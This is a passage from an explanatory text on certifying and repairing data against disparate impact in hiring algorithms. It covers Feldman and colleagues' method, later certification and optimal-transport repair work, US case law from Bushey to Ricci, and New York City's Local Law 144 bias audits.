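Feldman and colleagues tried the procedure on three data sets:

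| Data set | People | Group to predict | Favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | White or non-white | At least 70% on a firefighters' promotion exam |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Older or younger, divided at age 25 | A rating as a good credit risk |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Male or female | Income above $50,000 a year |

The Ricci data come from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, and the researchers counted everyone who reached the pass mark as promoted. For German Credit, they divided people at age 25 because earlier work had found the most discrimination at that cutoff.

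Feldman and colleagues then removed every column whose categories have no natural order, because their repair method needs values that it can rank. In the Adult data, one such column is "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife". A certificate for the remaining columns would not protect anyone from a company that used the original file.

Feldman and colleagues tested the original version of each data set and 20 repaired versions, ten from each of two methods that made the groups' values more alike step by step. The classifiers were logistic regression, a linear SVM and Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats each column as a separate bell curve. For each version, they compared the BER for predicting the protected attribute with the impact ratio for predicting the recorded outcome. They plotted the results for the original data and one of the two repair methods.

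A false certificate would appear on the plot as a point with a BER above the threshold and a ratio below 0.8. There were only a few, all very close to the 0.8 line, and the researchers thought errors in estimating $b$ had probably caused them. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses the rule, stating that any classifier above the BER threshold will have disparate impact.) Other points had a BER below the threshold but a ratio above 0.8. These are not necessarily mistakes, since a data set should fail if even one possible classifier has a low ratio. For every such version, at least one of the three classifiers had a ratio close to 0.8 or below it.

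The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. A certificate covers every classifier and every outcome, but the experiment tried only three classifiers on one outcome per data set. The researchers also trained the classifiers to give both outcomes equal weight. On the Adult data, where about a quarter of people earn more than $50,000, this pushes a classifier to select more people than it otherwise would. A certificate is least reliable when an employer selects very few people, and the experiment did not examine that case.

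### When the predictor is too weak

Naive Bayes predicted sex with a BER of 0.5 on several versions of the Adult data, no better than a coin toss. The impact ratios for income still varied among those versions, so the points formed a vertical line on the plot. Feldman and colleagues explain that the BER cannot rise above 0.5, while the ratio can keep improving.

Another explanation is that 0.5 was not the lowest possible BER. If it had been, every classifier would have selected men and women at the same rate, apart from chance differences. A ratio clearly below 1 means that the income classifier's decisions predicted sex better than the classifier trained to predict it. When Bob has a classifier's decisions, he can guard against this by calculating their BER as $(1+p_0-p_1)/2$ and using it if it is lower than his predictor's.

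A weak predictor can produce a false certificate even if Bob has the right value of $b$. Suppose the only information about applicants is their years of experience:

| Experience | Share of majority | Share of minority |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 30% | 35% |
| 5 to 10 years | 40% | 30% |
| Over 10 years | 30% | 35% |

A linear predictor has to put everyone on one side of a cut-off in the same group, and its lowest possible BER here is 0.475. If Alice plans to select 30 percent of the minority, the threshold is 0.4625 and Bob certifies the data. She then hires everyone with 5 to 10 years' experience, because she thinks the others are too inexperienced or overqualified. Her ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. A predictor that could pick out the middle band would have had a BER of 0.45, and Bob would have refused the certificate.

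Jovanović and colleagues found the same kind of error in an experiment on medical records. They measured the gap in selection rates with one neural network, then trained 24 other classifiers on the same processed data. Some had larger gaps, including some trained only for accuracy. Bob should therefore try several kinds of predictor and use the lowest BER.

### Small test sets

Feldman and colleagues kept a random third of the Ricci data for testing, about 39 people. If 23 of them are white and 16 are not, roughly the proportions among all 118, the standard error of a BER near 0.45 is about 0.08. For German Credit, with about 333 people in the test set and a fifth of them in the younger group, it is about 0.035. For Adult, with about 16,000 people in the test set, it is 0.004.

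These errors are large compared with the threshold's possible range, which runs from 0.375, if Alice selects the whole minority, to 0.5, if she selects almost none of it. Feldman and colleagues point out that a range of values for the BER gives a range of values for the ratio. If $b$ is 0.30 and the BER is between 0.44 and 0.48, the ratio is between 0.71 and 0.88, so Bob cannot tell whether the data should pass.

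To be more careful, Bob can subtract 1.645 standard errors from the measured BER, which gives a lower limit with 95 percent confidence, and compare that limit with the threshold. With the 39 people in the Ricci test set, even a measured BER of 0.5 has a lower limit of about 0.37, which is below every possible threshold, so a test set of this size cannot support a certificate. For German Credit, if Alice selected 60 percent of the younger group, the threshold would be 0.425, and Bob would need to measure a BER of about 0.48 for the lower limit to reach it.

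This correction accounts for chance error in the test sample, but not for a weak predictor. Bob could measure a weak predictor's BER very precisely on a million people and still be misled.

### Why most realistic data sets fail

One classifier with a low enough ratio is sufficient reason to refuse a certificate. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, supply such classifiers for a version of the Adult data with 29,825 people. The recorded incomes have an impact ratio of 0.36 for women compared with men. The researchers trained two kinds of classifier to predict income, with and without the protected attributes:

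| Income prediction | Ratio with protected attributes | Ratio without them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.30) | 0.27 (0.23 to 0.31) |
| Random forest | 0.32 (0.27 to 0.37) | 0.32 (0.28 to 0.38) |

The figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. Deleting the protected attributes made almost no difference, because the other columns carry much of the same information.

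A data set can also fail when no single column reveals sex. About 11 percent of the women in the Adult data earn more than $50,000. If Alice selected women at that rate, the threshold would be about 0.486. Suppose the data contained one bell-curve score whose averages for men and women differed by 0.05 standard deviations. The lowest BER would be 0.490, and the data would pass. With ten independent scores that each differed by that amount, a predictor could combine them and reach a BER of 0.469, so the data would fail. Employers and lenders usually have many more than ten columns.

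The certificate's strictness is appropriate if Alice might use any rule at all. But if she is an ordinary employer who wants to predict job performance, she may never use a rule nearly as bad as the worst one her data permit, and a refusal to certify her data gives her little guidance.

### Certificates that allow for sampling error

Later researchers have tried to replace Bob's estimate of the lowest BER with a proven limit. Jovanović and colleagues say a useful certificate should hold with a stated probability for a finite sample, without assumptions about how the data are distributed or which classifier people will train. They say it should also give an informative number on real data. Most earlier guarantees relied on the best possible predictor, which nobody could calculate.

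Their FARE method sorts people into a limited number of cells, which makes that calculation possible. They divide the certificate's total error allowance of 5 percent among three estimates: each group's share of the population, each group's share of every cell, and how common the cells are. A cell with few people gets a wide margin of error, so larger data sets tend to give tighter limits.

In one test on the Heritage Health medical records, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier using the cells had an accuracy of 79.3 percent and a gap in selection rates of 26.2 percentage points. The certificate limited the gap for any classifier to 39.1 points. All 24 additional classifiers stayed within this limit, although the researchers had trained half of them to be as unfair as possible. But a 39.1-point limit is useless for the four-fifths rule, because it corresponds to a BER of about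 0.30 and a certificate needs at least 0.40 to guarantee anything about the ratio. On three other prediction tasks, stricter settings reduced the limit to 12 points, which guarantees a ratio above 0.8 for classifiers that select more than 48 percent of the disadvantaged group. Accuracy on those tasks was between 63.0 and 69.5 percent.

Luo and colleagues, whose method lets the user choose the limit, tested it on the Adult data with limits of 4, 8, 12 and 16 percentage points and a 10 percent chance of exceeding them. Translated into the four-fifths rule, these limits mean:

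| Limit on the gap | Equivalent lowest BER | Ratio guaranteed above 0.8 if a classifier selects more than |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.48 | 16% of the disadvantaged group |
| 8 points | 0.46 | 32% |
| 12 points | 0.44 | 48% |
| 16 points | 0.42 | 64% |

They repeated the training 20 times with different random samples. On all three data sets, their method stayed within the chosen limit at least 90 percent of the time and returned a usable representation in at least 90 percent of runs. FARE was also reliable, but its certified limits were often several times larger than the gap the user wanted. Several older methods met the limit on the validation data but exceeded it on the test data, which is the false assurance Bob has to worry about.

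These are the strongest results so far for certifying data. But with only twenty runs, the true failure rate could have been as high as 14 percent even if none had exceeded the limit. The limits are also too loose for selective decisions. A classifier that selected 11 percent of women would not qualify under any row of the table, and with the 4-point limit its ratio could be as low as 0.73.

If a representation fails the final test, the software stops and does not try another on the same test data. This would be a sensible rule for any certificate. If an unfair representation had a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, a vendor who made ten independent attempts would get at least one pass about 65 percent of the time.

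### When the applicants change

Luo and colleagues assume that future applicants come from the same population as the data. Collecting more data can reduce sampling error but doesn't make this assumption true.

If more people from one group apply, the impact ratio does not necessarily change, because it compares the groups' selection rates. It can change if the new applicants differ from the earlier ones. For example, no rule could have a ratio below 0.83 on the data that recorded only whether people lived in the west. But a recruiting campaign in the west could bring in more minority applicants, so that only 30 percent of minority applicants live elsewhere, compared with 60 percent of majority applicants. An employer who rejects everyone from the west would then have a ratio of 0.5, so the old certificate would no longer hold even though the application form is the same.

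*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) addresses this problem for a given model. The method finds the worst disparity that the model would produce in any population within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the sample. This distance measures how much one would have to move the data to turn one population into the other. Choosing the distance is difficult in practice because an auditor rarely knows how much next year's applicants will differ from the sample.

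*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proposes training classifiers that remain stable when the mix of groups changes, so nobody has to know the future mix. This is more relevant to a change in each group's share of applicants than to a change within one group, such as the one the recruiting campaign caused.

### Certifying one model

The task is much easier if an auditor can see a model's decisions. The auditor can then calculate the impact ratio directly and put an interval around it, without having to find the best predictor of sex or race.

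Besse and colleagues derived a large-sample interval that is symmetrical around the ratio, unlike the one based on logarithms. For the employer who selected 20 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women, it runs from 0.34 to 1.16, compared with 0.44 to 1.29 for the logarithmic interval. With thousands of people, the two intervals are nearly the same.

Their formal test assumes that the ratio is 0.8 or less and passes a model only if the data give strong evidence against that assumption. They apply a different standard to German Credit, where the ratio by national origin was 0.77, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. Because the ratio was not significantly below 0.8, they conclude that the data do not demonstrate discrimination by the bank. That is correct, but the bank would not have passed their formal test.

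Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, reverse the burden of proof by issuing a certificate whenever the data do not rule out a difference of zero between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. To test whether the two rates could be equal, their method adjusts the weight of each person in the sample until the rates match, then measures how much the weights had to change. It needs no assumption about the shape of the data and runs several orders of magnitude faster than methods that repeatedly resample the data.

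That makes the certificate easier to get with less data, so a vendor could improve its chances by supplying fewer records. The employer with 50 men and 50 women would pass with a ratio of 0.75, because the sample is too small to rule out equal rates. An employer who selected 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,250 of 5,000 women would fail, even though its ratio is 0.90.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) replaces zero with a tolerance set in advance. An auditor declares a violation only if the lower confidence limit for the disparity is above the tolerance. This protects a company from a false accusation, but not finding a violation does not show that the model complies. A certificate under the four-fifths rule should require the whole confidence interval for the ratio to be above 0.8. Only the larger employer would pass that test.

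The two kinds of certificate compare as follows:

| | Certifying the data | Certifying one model |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor needs | Inputs and group labels | Decisions and group labels |
| Covers | Any classifier using only those inputs, above a stated selection rate | That model at that cut-off |
| Main difficulty | Finding the lowest possible BER | Collecting enough decisions |
| Needs repeating after | New inputs or different applicants | An update, a new cut-off or different applicants |

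A data certificate makes the most sense when many people will train classifiers on the same data, or when an employer will not let anyone see its decisions. In most other cases it is better to test the model, because data that permit a very unequal rule may also permit a useful model with an acceptable ratio. An auditor who tests the model has to keep track of updates. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies an auditor who sees only a sample of people with the model's decisions, while the owner can change the model after the audit. An employer who retrains its software every month could make last month's certificate obsolete without changing any column of the data.

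## Repairing data that fail the certificate

If Bob refuses to certify Alice's data, she can ask for a repaired version. Repair means changing the input data so that nobody can predict the protected attribute from them. Feldman and colleagues' method leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged, so Alice can still train a classifier to predict them. It also keeps people in the same order within their own group, so she can still tell stronger applicants from weaker ones.

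### Full repair

Full repair works on one column of numbers at a time. It finds each person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and gives the person the median of those values. If $F_x(y)$ is the share of group $x$ with a value of $y$ or less, and $F_x^{-1}(u)$ is the value at rank $u$ in that group, the new value is

$$\bar y=F_A^{-1}(F_x(y)),\qquad F_A^{-1}(u)=\text{median over all groups of }F_x^{-1}(u)$$

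Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. The women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and the men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. With two groups the median is halfway between the two values, so everyone's repaired score comes from a single curve with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 is two standard deviations above the men's mean, and a woman with 750 is two above the women's. Both receive 625. (The paper places them at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations is nearer the 98th.)

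A pass mark of 500 would select 69 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men before the repair, and 37 percent of each group after it. Any other pass mark would also give equal rates, because the two groups' repaired scores have the same distribution. But a woman and a man who both scored 500 would no longer have the same score. Hers would fall to 437.5, because 500 is below average for a woman in this example, and his would rise to 625.

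The median has a mathematical justification. The earthmover distance is a Wasserstein distance that counts both how much of the data has to move and how far. For a single column of numbers, the cheapest method is to match people by rank, so the distance is the average gap between the two groups' values at the same rank:

$$d(P,Q)=\int_0^1\left|F_P^{-1}(u)-F_Q^{-1}(u)\right|du$$

The repair can therefore treat each rank separately. Suppose the 90th-percentile scores in five groups are 50, 55, 70, 80 and 120. Moving them all to the median, 70, changes the scores by a total of 95 points, while moving them to the mean, 75, changes them by 100. The median gives the smallest total at every rank, so it also gives the smallest total earthmover distance. With only two groups, any target between the two values gives the same total, and the halfway point splits the movement equally.

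Real groups differ in size, so their ranks don't line up exactly. Feldman and colleagues divide every group into as many rank bands as the smallest group has members, and use the median value in each band. If the smallest group has 40 people and another has 80, each band in the larger group contains two people, who receive the same repaired value.

### Partial repair

Full repair may remove more information than Alice wants to lose. Feldman and colleagues offer two ways to repair the data partially, controlled by a number $\lambda$ from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair).

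The geometric version moves each value a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance to its fully repaired value:

$$\bar F_x^{-1}(u)=(1-\lambda)F_x^{-1}(u)+\lambda F_A^{-1}(u)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the man who scored 500 gets 562.5 and the woman who scored 750 gets 687.5. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group.

The combinatorial version instead moves each person part of the way through an ordered list of values. In the example with five groups, someone from the lowest group has 50, the first value in the list, and the median is the third. Half repair moves that person to the second value, 55, whereas the geometric version would give 60. A list for only two groups is too short to be useful, so in their experiments Feldman and colleagues used all the values recorded for the column.

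Combinatorial repair uses only values that occur in the data, which helps with a column such as the number of previous jobs. But it can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Feldman and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that more combinatorial repair always makes the data fairer.

### What repair cost in the 2015 experiments

Feldman and colleagues measured how much repair reduced balanced accuracy in predicting the recorded outcome. On the Adult data, full repair by sex reduced balanced accuracy from about 74 percent to 72 percent. On German Credit, repair by age reduced it from about 72 percent to 50 percent, which is no better than chance. All three of their data sets, including Ricci, had an impact ratio below 0.8 before repair, and repair could raise each ratio above 0.8.

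The German Credit result is surprising because repair keeps everyone's rank within their own age group, and those ranks should still help identify good borrowers. Feldman and colleagues suspected that the data set's credit ratings were the cause, since other fairness methods had shown a similar loss. Another possible cause is that many columns in German Credit contain only a few different values. People with the same value have no natural order, so the repair may have separated them arbitrarily.

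Some partial repairs pushed the ratio above 1, so that the classifier favoured the minority. Feldman and colleagues considered these repairs unfair to the majority. They found little difference between the two forms of partial repair.

Feldman and colleagues also repaired the Adult data by race and sex together, treating white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women as four groups. The loss was close to the larger of the losses from repairing by race alone and by sex alone, rather than their sum. The size of the data set probably helped, because even the smallest group had many members. However, the impact ratio they reported was an average of the other three groups' ratios to white men. Ratios of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 would average 0.9 even though one group fails the four-fifths rule.

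On the Adult and German Credit data, Feldman and colleagues reported better accuracy than three earlier fairness methods at any given level of fairness. Part of this advantage may have come from their classifiers. Even before any repair, their logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than the earlier researchers' version, possibly because they had set it to give both outcomes equal weight.

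Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested the repair alongside other methods in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. They found that changing only the random split between training and test data could noticeably change the results of fairness methods. A result from one split, as in the 2015 experiments, is therefore weak evidence of how much repair will reduce accuracy on new data. Three of the researchers had also worked on the 2015 paper, so the comparison was not fully independent, but the finding about splits does not favor their own method.

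The repair is now available in the AIF360 toolkit as the "Disparate Impact Remover". *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) reports a large study of applying several of the toolkit's fairness methods in succession. The researchers did not establish why some combinations work better than others, and wanted tests on more data sets before generalising. An employer therefore has to measure on its own data how much accuracy the repair loses.

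### Why repairing each column separately can fail

Feldman and colleagues prove that full repair makes group membership unpredictable when the data contain a single column. When there are several columns, they repair each one separately. The proof does not cover this case, because two groups can have the same distribution of values in every column and still differ in which values occur together.

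Suppose applicants take two tests, and the scores on each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups. In group A the two scores have a correlation of +0.9, so people who do well on one test usually do well on the other. In group B the correlation is −0.9, so people who do well on one usually do badly on the other. Full repair changes nothing, because each test's scores already have the same distribution in both groups.

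But the two scores together reveal a great deal. If Alice selects everyone whose scores have a positive product, meaning that both are above average or both are below it, she selects a share of

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. This comes to about 86 percent of group A and 14 percent of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.17. The same rule predicts group membership with a BER of 0.14, so Bob should refuse to certify the repaired data.

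Very few employers would select people by the product of two scores, but many add scores together. If Alice selects everyone whose total is above 1, she takes 30 percent of group A and 1 percent of group B. The totals vary much more in group A because people in that group who score high on one test tend to score high on the other.

Smaller differences in correlation can also matter when few people are selected. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other, and Alice selects everyone with a total above 3. She selects 4.2 percent of the first group and 3.1 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.75. Bob should therefore run the certification test again after a repair, using a predictor that can combine columns.

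### Repairing the columns together

Del Barrio and colleagues (Gordaliza and colleagues in the 2019 conference version) repair all the columns at once. They use optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. If the two groups are the same size, the method pairs each person in one group with a person in the other, minimising the total squared distance between partners, and gives both partners the record halfway between their own. If the sizes differ, it moves everyone's record towards a weighted average of the two distributions, called the Wasserstein barycentre, in which the larger group has more weight.

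In the example with correlations of +0.9 and −0.9, joint repair with equal weights gives both groups the same distribution of scores, with no correlation between the tests. The rule based on the product then selects half of each group. A person in group A who scored 1 on both tests ends up with about 0.61 on both, while a person in group B with the same scores ends up with about 2.68. The person in group B gets higher repaired scores because scoring well on both tests is rare in group B but common in group A.

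Del Barrio and colleagues also limit the loss of accuracy. They compare the best possible classifier on the repaired data with the best one that can use both the original data and the protected attribute. The extra error is at most

$$2\sqrt2\,K\,D$$

where $D$ is the typical distance (the root mean square) that the repair moves people's records, and $K$ measures how sharply the probability of the true outcome changes as the records change. The barycentre gives the smallest $D$, which is a reason for choosing it as the target. However, the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, and Alice is unlikely to know $K$.

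They tested the method on 2,500 people from the Adult data, using five numerical columns to predict income. Unlike Feldman and colleagues, they trained the classifiers on unrepaired data and repaired only the test data.

| Repair | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each column separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
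| Joint, one new record per person | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Joint, several weighted records per person | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

The small increases in error matter because a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would be wrong only about a quarter of the time. Repairing each column separately removed more than half of the random forest's advantage over that classifier.

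Joint repair did better than separate repair only when each person could have several records. With one record per person, it made more errors than the 2015 method and brought the ratio no closer to 1. Exact matching is usually impossible when one group is larger, so joint repair splits a person into weighted copies and matches each copy with a different partner. That makes the groups' repaired data identical, but the classifier might accept some copies of an applicant and reject others, and Alice has to make a single decision about each person. She could pick one copy at random according to the weights, but then luck would partly determine who gets the job.

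Del Barrio and colleagues also found a flaw in geometric partial repair. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly between 20 and 30 and women's between 70 and 80. After 80 percent of the repair, men's scores run from 40 to 50 and women's from 50 to 60. Anyone can still tell the groups apart perfectly, because geometric repair moves the groups' scores closer together, while the certificate depends on how much the scores overlap. The flaw matters less when the groups already overlap a good deal. For two bell curves half a standard deviation apart, a 50 percent repair cuts the total variation distance from about 0.20 to 0.10.

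Their alternative is random repair, which gives each person the fully repaired record with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves the original unchanged. The total variation distance after the repair is then at most $1-\lambda$. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) identifies this tighter control as the method's advantage over geometric repair. With $\lambda=0.9$ the distance is at most 0.10, so a certificate would cover any rule that selects more than 40 percent of the minority. On the Adult data, logistic regression needed 30 percent random repair or 55 percent geometric repair for the confidence interval to reach a ratio of 0.8, with errors of 20.7 and 21.4 percent respectively. The random forest needed 50 percent with either method, with errors of 19.3 percent for random repair and 20.8 percent for geometric repair.

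Random repair can treat two identical applicants differently. Two men who both scored 500 on the invented test might end up with 500 and 625 because of a random draw. That may be acceptable in a research data set, but an employer would struggle to explain it to the man whose score stayed at 500.

A matching calculated from a sample covers only the people in that sample, so an employer needs a way to repair the next applicant's record. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends joint repair by fitting a smooth function through the matched points. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) uses a small research data set to calculate a repair for a much larger archive. It calculates the repair separately for each value of an unprotected attribute, and moves both groups halfway toward each other so that the expected transport cost is the same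 for each.

### Race-norming and the ban on adjusting scores

All these repairs change a person's record according to their group, which creates a legal problem. The US Labor Department's Employment Service did something similar in the 1980s. State employment offices used its General Aptitude Test Battery to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. Black and Hispanic test-takers had lower average scores, and the service feared that employers would avoid the battery because of its adverse impact. It gave the offices separate conversion tables for Black, Hispanic and all other applicants, so each person received a percentile within their own group. *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (Gottfredson, 1994), a critical account, gives an example from one family of skilled jobs. A raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone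 else at the 38th.

This practice became known as race-norming. Full repair of a single test score by race would put applicants in the same order as race-norming, because it starts with the same within-group percentile and converts it to a common scale, which does not change anyone's position.

The Justice Department threatened to sue the Employment Service for discriminating against white applicants. In 1986 the two agreed that the service would not expand the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had studied it. In 1989 the committee supported adjusting scores. It argued that the battery predicted job performance only modestly and that its mistakes fell more heavily on minority workers, who were less likely to be referred than others who would do the job equally well.

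Gottfredson objects that the committee presented a political choice as a scientific finding. She also argues that the remedy was poorly suited to helping capable people with low scores, as the committee intended, because an employer who hires from the top of the list will mostly hire minority applicants who already had high scores. Her second objection is a fair criticism of who benefited from the adjustment, but it does not answer the committee's point about whom the test's mistakes harmed.

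Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, the same law that wrote disparate impact into Title VII. As *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) explains, the Act forbids employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", or use different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race. The ban also covers colour, religion, sex and national origin. In 2006 a federal appeals court applied it to Shreveport, which had separated civil service exam scores by race and sex. If Alice repaired applicants' test scores by race or sex and hired from the results, she would be doing what the Act forbids. It is less clear whether the ban covers other columns, such as years of experience, but repairing them by race could still be disparate treatment.

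### From *Bushey* to *Ricci*

Before 1991, courts sometimes accepted such adjustments. In January 1982, 275 officers in New York's prisons took an examination for promotion to captain. Eight of the 32 minority candidates passed (25 percent), compared with 119 of the 243 others (49 percent), for an impact ratio of 0.51. No minority officer held a permanent post as captain at the time, and minority candidates had already sued the state over two earlier promotion examinations. To avoid another suit, the state put the two groups' scores on separate curves with the same mean. Eight more minority candidates passed, raising their pass rate to 50 percent, and all 119 of the others who had passed still did.

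White officers and other nonminority candidates sued. The trial court found that the adjustment broke Title VII, but the Second Circuit reversed in *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Com'n* (1984). It held that the gap in pass rates was enough for a prima facie case, and that the state could act on it without first proving that it had no defence. Otherwise, employers would have to wait for a lawsuit before correcting a problem. The court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the adjustment had unnecessarily harmed the nonminority candidates.

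That question mattered even though nobody had been removed from the list. The state promoted people in order of rank, and the adjustment raised the score of every minority candidate, including those who had already passed. Justice William Rehnquist pointed this out in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision not to hear *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Commission* (1985). The highest-scoring minority candidate had become the highest-scoring candidate overall, and others had moved down. Counting only how many people pass therefore misses part of a repair's effect.

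The 1991 ban ruled out this way of correcting a test. *Ricci* concerned another, throwing out the results. In 2003, New Haven gave promotion examinations to 118 firefighters. On the examination for lieutenant, 58 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 32 percent of Black and 20 percent of Hispanic candidates. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit if it used them, and the firefighters who had expected promotion sued.

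In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the city had committed disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step to avoid disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The pass rates clearly failed the four-fifths rule, but Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that this was not enough. The city would have been liable only if the examinations were not job-related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less adverse impact, and it lacked strong evidence of either. The Court added that this standard fits with the ban on adjusting scores by race.

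An impact ratio below 0.8 or a data set that fails Bob's certificate is therefore not enough to justify a repair by race. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in an appendix but did not resolve it. They describe *Ricci* as presenting a "circularity" that any repair has to address.

### Can an employer repair data without using race?

Feldman and colleagues suggest that a repair could group people by something other than the protected attribute. They compare this with a Texas law that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas. The university ranks students within their own school, much as the repair ranks people within their own group, and a student's school is correlated with race.

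Suppose a university admits 20 students from two schools, one with 80 white and 20 Black students and the other with 20 white and 80 Black students. If the best 20 overall all came from the first school, the university might admit 16 white and 4 Black students. That is 16 percent of the white students and 4 percent of the Black students, a ratio of 0.25. If it instead took the top ten from each school, and they matched the school's racial mix, it would admit 10 percent of each group. But if both schools had 50 white and 50 Black students, taking the top ten from each would not reduce a racial gap within each school. The method depends on segregation between schools, and it does not guarantee that the result will pass Bob's certificate.

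The comparison also has limited legal value for employers. The Texas law is about university admissions, which Title VII does not cover, and Feldman and colleagues noted that practices like theirs had recently received legal scrutiny. An employer that grouped applicants by school or district would avoid using race directly, but if it chose the grouping to change the racial result, a rejected applicant could still argue that race was the reason.

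A stronger reply distinguishes between changing individuals' scores and designing a better test. In *Ricci*, Kennedy wrote that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. For example, an employer might have two models that predict job performance equally well on past data, with impact ratios of 0.70 and 0.85. If it chooses the model with the 0.85 ratio before anyone applies, it will score every applicant with the same formula, and nobody will lose a result they have already earned. *Ricci* concerned a conventional examination, so how far this reasoning extends to software is debatable.

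However courts settle that point, the repair in its original form remains a problem because it needs each applicant's group to calculate their new record. Alice could try to avoid this by repairing only the training data and applying the model to applicants' original records. Everyone would face the same formula, but the guarantee would no longer hold. If a model trained on the invented test scores learned to select people with a repaired score above 500, and Alice applied that pass mark to the original scores, she would again select 69 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men.

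Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, propose a way around the problem that builds on banding, an established practice in personnel selection. An employer treats candidates as tied if the difference between their scores is too small to be reliable. If a test is accurate only to within three points, a candidate with 83 has not clearly done better than one with 81, and the employer can choose between them on other grounds. Banding does not change the scores, so it is easier to reconcile with the 1991 ban, although an employer that broke ties by race would face the same objection as before. Banding is also a much weaker remedy than repair. A three-point band makes little difference when two groups' averages are 150 points apart, as they are in the invented test scores.

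## Reading published audits of hiring algorithms

Much of the public evidence on the adverse impact of hiring software comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required annual bias audits since July 2023. These audits list a selection rate and an impact ratio for each group. Before relying on a ratio, a reader needs to know whose applications the auditor counted and whose it left out, which stage of hiring the figures describe, what cut-off the auditor used, and who paid for the audit and decided whether to publish it.

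### What Local Law 144 requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details. The law covers hiring and promotion software if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. A covered employer must get an independent audit at least once a year, post a summary on its website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

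The rule has two formulas for the impact ratio. If the software selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's, as under the Uniform Guidelines. If the software produces a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{scoring rate of the group}}{\text{scoring rate of the highest-scoring group}}$$

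The city also requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, which the federal agencies did not.

In one of the DCWP's examples, a résumé-screening tool selects 48 percent of men and 47 percent of women, and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84. But when sex and race are combined, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

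Auditors may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. They must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. The 17 women in the example are less than 1 percent of applicants, so an auditor could have omitted the only ratio below 0.8. A ratio based on 17 people is unreliable, but the omissions tend to affect the same groups across audits, especially Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

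Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio. In the DCWP's other example, an employer uses software to score applicants for "culture fit". 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio is 0.33. The employer could post that result and keep using the software without breaking the law. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and the posted result might help a rejected applicant sue.

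### A pass at the median, a fail at the cut-off

About half of all applicants score above the median, whatever share of them the employer actually selects. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, the median score is 60, and the employer interviews only people who score above 85:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60, the median | 520 (52%) | 480 (48%) | 0.92 |
| Above 85, the employer's cut-off | 150 (15%) | 90 (9%) | 0.60 |

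The auditor would report 0.92, although women get interviews at three-fifths the rate of men. The rule does not require the summary to include the employer's cut-off or the full range of scores, so a reader could not calculate the second row. With two groups of equal size, the median-based ratio drops below 0.8 only if more than about 56 percent of one group scores above the median. Conversely, an employer that rejects only the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants may have a better ratio than its audit shows.

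In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They call the median an unrealistic threshold because employers set their own, and they want auditors to report disparities at every point in the distribution of scores. Until auditors do that, a median-based ratio is useful mainly for comparing tools, and a reader interested in one employer has to ask what score that employer requires for an interview.

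### Whose applicants, and at which stage

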